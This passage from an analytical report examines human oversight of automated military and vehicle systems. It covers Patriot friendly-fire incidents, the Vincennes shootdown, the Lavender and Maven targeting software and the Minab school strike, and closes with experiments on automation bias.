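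NHTSA will have less control over such fleets if it changes the standards instead of granting exemptions. An exemption limits the number of vehicles, comes with conditions and can end early. A company that meets the revised standards would need no exemption, so it would face no such limit. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, four times what Zoox may deploy now. NHTSA could still order recalls, and it could bring back the pedal requirement by writing another rule. But federal safety standards generally apply to cars when they are new, so robotaxis already on the road would not have to add a pedal.

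## The Patriot missile system's shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003

Zoox removed the controls a person could use to overrule its software, but the crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, can still overrule the system. They can withhold fire, switch off the automatic mode or destroy an interceptor in flight. Even so, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft.

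### Why air defence delegated early

A ballistic missile burns its fuel soon after launch and then follows an arc to its target, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance, and assuming the most efficient path, the flight lasts about

√(2 × range ÷ gravitational acceleration).

A missile fired from 150 km away would take about 175 seconds to reach its target (√(2 × 150,000 ÷ 9.8)). Slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 20 seconds for radar and other sensors to detect a launch. If the interceptor must launch 40 seconds before impact to hit the missile at a safe height, the crew has just under two minutes to decide. With ten missiles in the air at once, it has less than 12 seconds for each.

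In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traced the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s US defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when shooting at the wrong object would have mattered far less than missing a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft.

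Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left crews too little time to use the more manual mode, so they switched to the automatic one. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode and kept using it, although scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit.

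### How Patriot decides to fire

Patriot's radar detects an object and measures its height, speed and course. Software compares these with stored descriptions of aircraft and several kinds of missile to classify the object. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but no reply can mean an enemy, a broken transmitter or the wrong codes.

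The software then ranks the threats by where and when they are likely to hit, which also saves interceptors. In 2003, US forces did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". In both modes, the operator starts from a classification the software has already made. To reject it, the operator needs information from another source, such as a second radar, and enough time to use it.

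### The Tornado

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote in a summary of its review of Patriot that the units in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not to shoot at aircraft. The units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply, and the crew fired. The interceptor killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

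The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several failures led to the shootdown. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado could meet them. Investigators thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

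The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted set of codes might still have identified the aircraft, but the Patriot battery had not loaded them. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them that the aircraft was friendly and had a broken transmitter.

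The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more convincing, because a defence that mistakes any aircraft for a missile if it sends no IFF signal and is on the wrong path depends too heavily on one transmitter.

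### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and track targets, but no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. A command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then reported a missile too. Each report made the others seem more reliable, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), an account of Central Command's findings.

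There was no missile. Hawley attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) explained that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent evidence, because the same interference had misled both batteries.

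The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found White's jet and hit it.

Central Command's summary instead said the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. It also found that soldiers had violated launch procedures but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley's version is more specific, and he discussed the case with the Army's investigators. If he is right, the standby rule failed because it added a human step without changing what the machine would do next. In his account, the order to get ready caused the system to fire, and the officer either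 did not know it would or forgot under pressure. Semi-automatic mode would have required separate authorisation to fire, though an officer who believed the incoming missile was real might have given it anyway.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not destroyed the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair to a crew that had done what the Army trained it to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

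### Few errors and fewer enemies

Patriot fired on friendly aircraft twice in 30 days, during which the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights. That is only one mistake for every 20,500 flights. But Patriot engaged just nine enemy missiles in the same period, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against its own side.

The share of engagements that are mistaken is

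wrong engagements ÷ (wrong engagements + real ones).

The same two errors would have made up about 2 percent of the total (2 ÷ 92) if there had been 90 enemy missiles, and 67 percent (2 ÷ 3) if there had been only one. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the number of enemy missiles as well as on how good the system is. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust them, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

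Delegating decisions to the Patriot system worked against missiles. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same problem in power stations. Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. A senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

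After 1991 the Army had put less experienced people in its Patriot crews and given them less training. That training was mostly rote drills, which prepared crews for expected situations but did little to teach them when to doubt the machine. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules on human control. He also came to doubt that training could make anyone reliable at supervising an automated system.

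Ding placed more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changing its basic design was too expensive. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. A similar failure contributed to the deaths of 28 US soldiers in 1991, when Patriot failed to stop a Scud because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

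The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but Ding doubted that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the authority to hold fire, so a working link to headquarters would probably have helped them more than additional authority.

### The Vincennes: a crew with the right data

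People can also make the wrong decision when the machine's data are correct. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the seven minutes between the first detection and the decision to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. An operator picked up a military IFF signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Medical experts thought that stress then led another crew member to see the descent he expected, an effect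 they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer advising the captain passed on the report of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

The crew's mistake was partly due to the ship's computer and displays. The captain asked about the airliner by its original track number, 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a US Navy jet. He was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet but not the airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The ship's large displays also could not show altitude in real time. Ding reported that an engineer had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings in their heads.

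Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

Another American captain nearby had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, but he said nothing because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had better information. The *Vincennes* crew might have spared the airliner by following the altitude data more closely, whereas the Patriot crews needed to doubt their system. Simply telling crews to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have prevented both kinds of accident.

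### Why the Army narrowed the machine's authority

After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This was the closest the military came to returning the decision to people. The change required only an order, but an incoming ballistic missile would often have arrived before permission to fire did. Hawley wrote that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the military never learned how much harm the rule would have done.

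Such a rule can work against ballistic missiles only if commanders approve a whole class of targets in advance, which leaves each shot to the crew and its software. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot launches in 2017, but the software continued to track and classify targets, and no crew could do that work by hand in the time available.

Limiting automatic fire at anything that might be an aircraft, and waiting for confirmation instead, would have given up almost no protection, because Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion. Full manual control would have put at risk everyone the nine missiles threatened. By the reversal sum, only the narrower change was likely to be worth making.

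The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It added oversight to the chain of command for launches and changed the software and displays. Crews now practise with cases like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that introduces less experienced crews to complex decisions.

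Hawley found these changes incomplete. As of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. In 2018 Raytheon was working on the first new look for Patriot's displays in decades, according to Defense News' *Raytheon’s new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less ‘Pong’* (2018).

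The Army's newer command network, IBCS, more directly addresses the isolation of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, because it lets a unit use data from other radars. This should help a crew recognise a friendly aircraft if the other radars supply independent evidence. In the F/A-18 case, sharing reports only made everyone more confident in the same mistake.

### Missiles and drones in 2025 and 2026

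The need to act quickly has grown since 2003. In June 2025, Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al-Udeid air base in Qatar, which US and Qatari forces defended. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, announced the defense as a success, and the Pentagon later confirmed that one missile hit the base. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the defense the largest single Patriot engagement in US history and said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail.

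Despite his criticism, Hawley supported a high level of automation against attacks by many missiles at once, which can overwhelm operators who insist on checking every target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons likewise exempts some human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from its extra review.

Friendly fire still happens when people make the decision to shoot. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also uses Aegis, fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. The investigation, quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had rejoined its carrier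 group only three days earlier, with too little joint training. On December 4, 2026, a US aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. The military blamed "incorrect targeting", according to Phillips's *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026).

Drones pose a different problem because so many can arrive at once. There is usually time to ask a person before firing at a single slow drone. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, flies at about 185 km/h, so if a radar detects one 30 km away, the defenders have almost ten minutes to check what it is. But Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 drones and decoys in one night in September 2025, and software can help to sort and assign so many targets. Ukraine saves most of its Patriot interceptors, which cost millions of dollars each, for ballistic missiles, and relies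 mainly on guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones against the Shaheds.

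## Software that proposes targets: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in the US military

A Patriot crew has a minute or two to reject what its software reports. Officers planning air strikes on ground targets often have longer, but software increasingly chooses which targets they see. Israel's Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, while the US military's Maven Smart System helps staff find targets and plan attacks on them. Both are decision-support systems, so a person is formally "in the loop", and both militaries say that people make the final decision.

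### How data becomes a target

The process starts with surveillance data, such as phone records, locations, photographs and social media contacts. Engineers give the software examples of known militants, and it learns which characteristics the militants share. It then scores other people by how closely they resemble the examples. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggested useful characteristics in a book, such as frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

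Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a possible target. An analyst is then supposed to check each name against other evidence. If that evidence supports the selection, officers locate the person, estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and choose a weapon. A commander then approves or rejects the attack.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal because militants are a small part of the population. Suppose 30,000 of a million adults are militants. A high threshold marks 80 percent of the militants and 0.3 percent of everyone else, which is 24,000 militants and about 2,900 other people. A lower one marks 90 percent and 1 percent, which is 27,000 militants and 9,700 other people.

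| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Militants marked | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Other people marked | 2,910 | 9,700 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 11% | 26% |

Lowering the threshold adds 3,000 militants and 6,790 non-militants to the list. An officer who approves names one at a time may not notice, because the new names look like the old ones.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

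The +972 investigation, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and only after a long process of gathering evidence on each one. After Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, the army extended these home bombings to every member of Hamas's military wing. That meant tens of thousands of people, including junior members the army had not routinely tracked.

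Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90 percent of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name.

A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since the military wings of the armed groups had no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill, but two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted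 man came home, and the air force often bombed the house with his family inside.

Checking that the target was male could not catch the most common mistake B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Lavender also marked people with the same name as a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's. Some of these errors probably came from the training data. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists had included civil defence workers among the examples of Hamas operatives.

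B. also said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold.

### The arithmetic of a 20-second check

If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could finish it in less than three days.

The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so the 3,700 is not a count of people killed by mistake. The error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate would probably have risen whenever officers lowered the threshold. The check on the sample also tested for links to Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing.

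A more careful check of half an hour per name would have taken 18,500 hours for the whole list, and the army would have needed 90 times as many reviewers to finish in the same time. The extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at new evidence, for example on who was now carrying a phone.

### The Israeli military's denial, and later reporting

The military rejected this account. In a statement published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians for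 each strike.

The military's denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, which +972 obtained on video. He described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said people set the threshold and made the decisions. The lecture supports the claim that a scoring system existed, but not the claim that officers approved its results in 20 seconds. On that point, the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate.

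Later work has not settled the dispute. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the Israeli military did not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the systems.

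Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* found population data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, including the surnames of the largest extended families in each block. This is direct evidence of how detailed the military's records of Gaza's residents were, but not of how it chose targets. The military did not answer the group's detailed questions. A later legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point reported that Israel had also built a large facial recognition system in Gaza.

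According to +972's sources, the army had stopped generating junior militants as targets in large numbers by April 2024, partly because of American pressure. One officer said the bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's list only about two weeks into the war. By April, Israel had also destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza, which made software that linked people to their homes less useful. None of the officers quoted cited Lavender's error rate as a reason for stopping.

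### Maven from 2017 to the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. At the time, analysts often spent 16 hours a day watching the footage, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since become the main contractor.

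The Pentagon runs the Maven programme, but Palantir builds the Maven Smart System on software it also sells to police forces and businesses. The Pentagon has raised the contract's maximum value from $480 million to about $1.3 billion through 2029.

Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Staff can move possible targets it detects into a queue for commanders to consider. Stanley said in a demonstration quoted by KTVZ that people previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways to hit them, including the fuel and munitions each would need. A language model summarises relevant documents.

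By January 2026, every major US combatant command and NATO's operations command were using Maven, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. In May, Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users and was becoming a "program of record", which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's budget.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, found that the US and Israeli campaign began at a faster pace than any recent campaign by either country. Israel hit about half as many targets a day at the start of the Gaza war.

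Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling the 13,000 strikes. The software probably mattered, but how much is unclear. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the first 1,000 or so targets came from a list US Central Command had kept for years. It attributed a later rise in the pace of strikes to the weakening of Iran's air defences, which let US aircraft use cheaper and more plentiful bombs.

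### Claims about speed and staff

Stanley told Congress that the software had cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and that coordinating targets across the region had gone from weeks to hours. He did not say where either measurement started and stopped, so the figures do not show how long a person spent considering a strike.

According to a common claim from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff who worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the pace of the Iran campaign, 2,000 people working 12-hour shifts could give each target about 70 hours of staff time, while 20 people could give it 42 minutes. The US military has not published how many people worked on targets for Iran.

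The claim is about output and doesn't establish whether the targets were as accurate. In Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed in Iran.

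### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence so far points mainly to old intelligence and to people who did not check it, though many people quickly blamed AI.

The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. US Central Command nevertheless used outdated information to create the strike coordinates, according to the military's preliminary findings, which Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

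Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They thought AI could have prevented the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images, or simply by searching the internet for the school.

In July, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. Officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, the error was the opposite of automation bias, because people ignored correct warnings from a computer. But they may have done so to keep up a pace of strikes that software had helped make possible.

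A panel of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the missile was aimed at the school building. That conclusion fits the explanation that the missile hit its assigned target and the intelligence was wrong. The panel also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the report.

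Military investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by mid-September, so outsiders cannot tell whether Maven suggested the site, moved it up the list or played no part. In March, Central Command declined to answer questions about AI's role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Even if AI did not choose the school as a target, software that speeds up strikes can increase the number of mistakes. If one strike in 200 hits the wrong place, a campaign of 1,300 strikes will include about 7 mistakes and a campaign of 13,000 will include 65. To keep the larger campaign to 7 mistakes, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

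### Whether human judgment survives

Supporters say these systems help people exercise judgment. The retired US general David Deptula distinguished AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it (Task & Purpose). On this view, commanders still make the important decision, and Maven gives them better information for making it.

Critics reply that whoever designs the system has already made much of the decision. For Lavender, somebody had to decide whether a civil defence worker counted as a member of Hamas and how high a score was enough to mark a person. Those choices affected thousands of people, while B. made almost no choice when he approved a name. Setting values in advance, as DeWees and colleagues proposed, would shift judgment in the same way.

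*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) extended this argument to AI agents built on language models. Older software raises an alert when something meets conditions that people set in advance. An agent can take a plain-language instruction, such as "find which of these trucks holds a hostage", and work out the steps itself. It decides which sensors to use, which reports to rely on when they conflict, and when it has enough evidence to stop. The commander can reject its conclusion but cannot easily reconstruct all these choices, especially in a hurry.

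Davidovic concluded that some of these agents are incompatible with the human judgment that international proposals on military AI call for. She thought banning them was unrealistic. She also acknowledged that it is unclear how much militaries have used such agents to combine battlefield data.

Commanders also depended on other people's choices before they had such software. Analysts decided what to put in a briefing, and an old target list may have led reviewers to mistake a school in Minab for a military base. People's judgment can be worse than a machine's. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But a commander can ask an analyst to explain a doubtful case, and different analysts are less likely than one program to make the same mistake thousands of times.

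Militaries can partly measure whether human approval adds anything. If 10 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent of them, at least nine in ten errors get through, even if the reviewers sincerely believe they are in charge. Neither military has published its rejection rate. They could also insert known errors into the queue and count how many reviewers catch, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans and researchers do in experiments on whether people reject bad machine advice.

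### What a slower review would cost

A military can narrow this kind of software's role just by ordering a higher threshold or a second source for each target. B. said the Israeli army cut the number of civilian deaths it allowed per junior militant from 15 to five after about a week, then raised it again because the lower limit made attacks difficult.

The harder problem is that commanders come to expect a steady supply of targets. B. said his superiors shouted at officers to bring them more. Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Under that pressure, an officer who takes an hour to check a name appears to be delaying attacks.

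A slower review would cost little money. Spending two more hours reviewing each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have taken 26,000 hours, or 57 analysts working 12-hour shifts for all 38 days. At $1,000 per analyst per day, that comes to about $2.2 million, less than the $3.5 million that CSIS gives as the price of one Tomahawk missile.

The delay would matter more for a mobile missile launcher, which may be gone in two hours, than for a building on a years-old list, which will still be there. Fifty analysts could have spent two hours on each of the first 1,000 targets in a single working week before the war began. By the reversal sum, a slower check looks well worthwhile for fixed targets but might not be for launchers.

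But the military must still have the analysts. Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that US forces had improved their safeguards in recent years, including with teams that advised on the civilians around a target. Such people take time to train, so a military that has cut its targeting staff because of Maven cannot replace them in the middle of a campaign. Returning to fully manual targeting would be even harder, because a command that had gone from 2,000 people to 20 would need to find 1,980 more and possibly restore the older systems that Maven replaced. Replacing the language model inside Maven, as the Pentagon set out to do in 2026, does not reduce the military's dependence on Maven.

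Central Command has responded to Minab by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That is reasonable if software can spot a new wall or a school entrance that a tired analyst would miss. But if officials ignored the earlier warnings, more warnings may not help. A stronger safeguard would be software that blocks a target with outdated intelligence until somebody has rechecked it.

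## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine and keep their skill

A person who approves targets or supervises a car is a safeguard only if they notice when the machine is wrong and overrule it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, mostly by giving people computer advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Some people follow the bad advice (automation bias), and others reject good advice (algorithm aversion). A few studies have measured whether people who work with a machine can still do the job without it.

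### The cockpit studies of the 1990s

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press.

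These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. The average scores below come from Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA. The unaided score for false instructions is the total minus the other two rows.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
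|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a false instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its false instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. On average they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 percent. Since these students already believed the aid was fallible, telling people that a machine can be wrong may achieve little.

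The aid still did more good than harm. It added about 11 correct responses where it was right and cost about 6 where it was wrong. That is a gain of 0.127 per right event and a loss of 0.516 per wrong one, so if the students' behaviour stayed the same, the aid would stop helping when its share of wrong events, p, satisfied

0.127 × (1 − p) = 0.516 × p,

which gives about 20 percent. In the experiment it was 12 percent. But this treats all errors as equally serious. If each error the aid caused were twice as costly as each one it prevented, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a weapon, where following a false instruction can kill someone, the difference could be much larger.

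Professional pilots made the same mistake. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, and none of these appeared. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, Aviation Today reported, though they said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify doing so.

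### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test with a military task. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in training, and whether it was right.

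Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They concluded that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

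The evidence is weakest for the experts, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching answers also does not necessarily show automation bias, since the advice was often right. A better sign of good judgment is the share of switches that corrected a mistake. Among people who did badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

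People also judged human and AI advisers by different standards. They switched most often when the adviser was a fully tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

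| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched after advice from a fully tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also considered how well tested the adviser was, while the public followed well-tested and less-tested advisers about equally.

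Some of the public's switching may have been sensible. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a tested adviser. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better judgment, but their design cannot separate its effect from differences in who goes to West Point.

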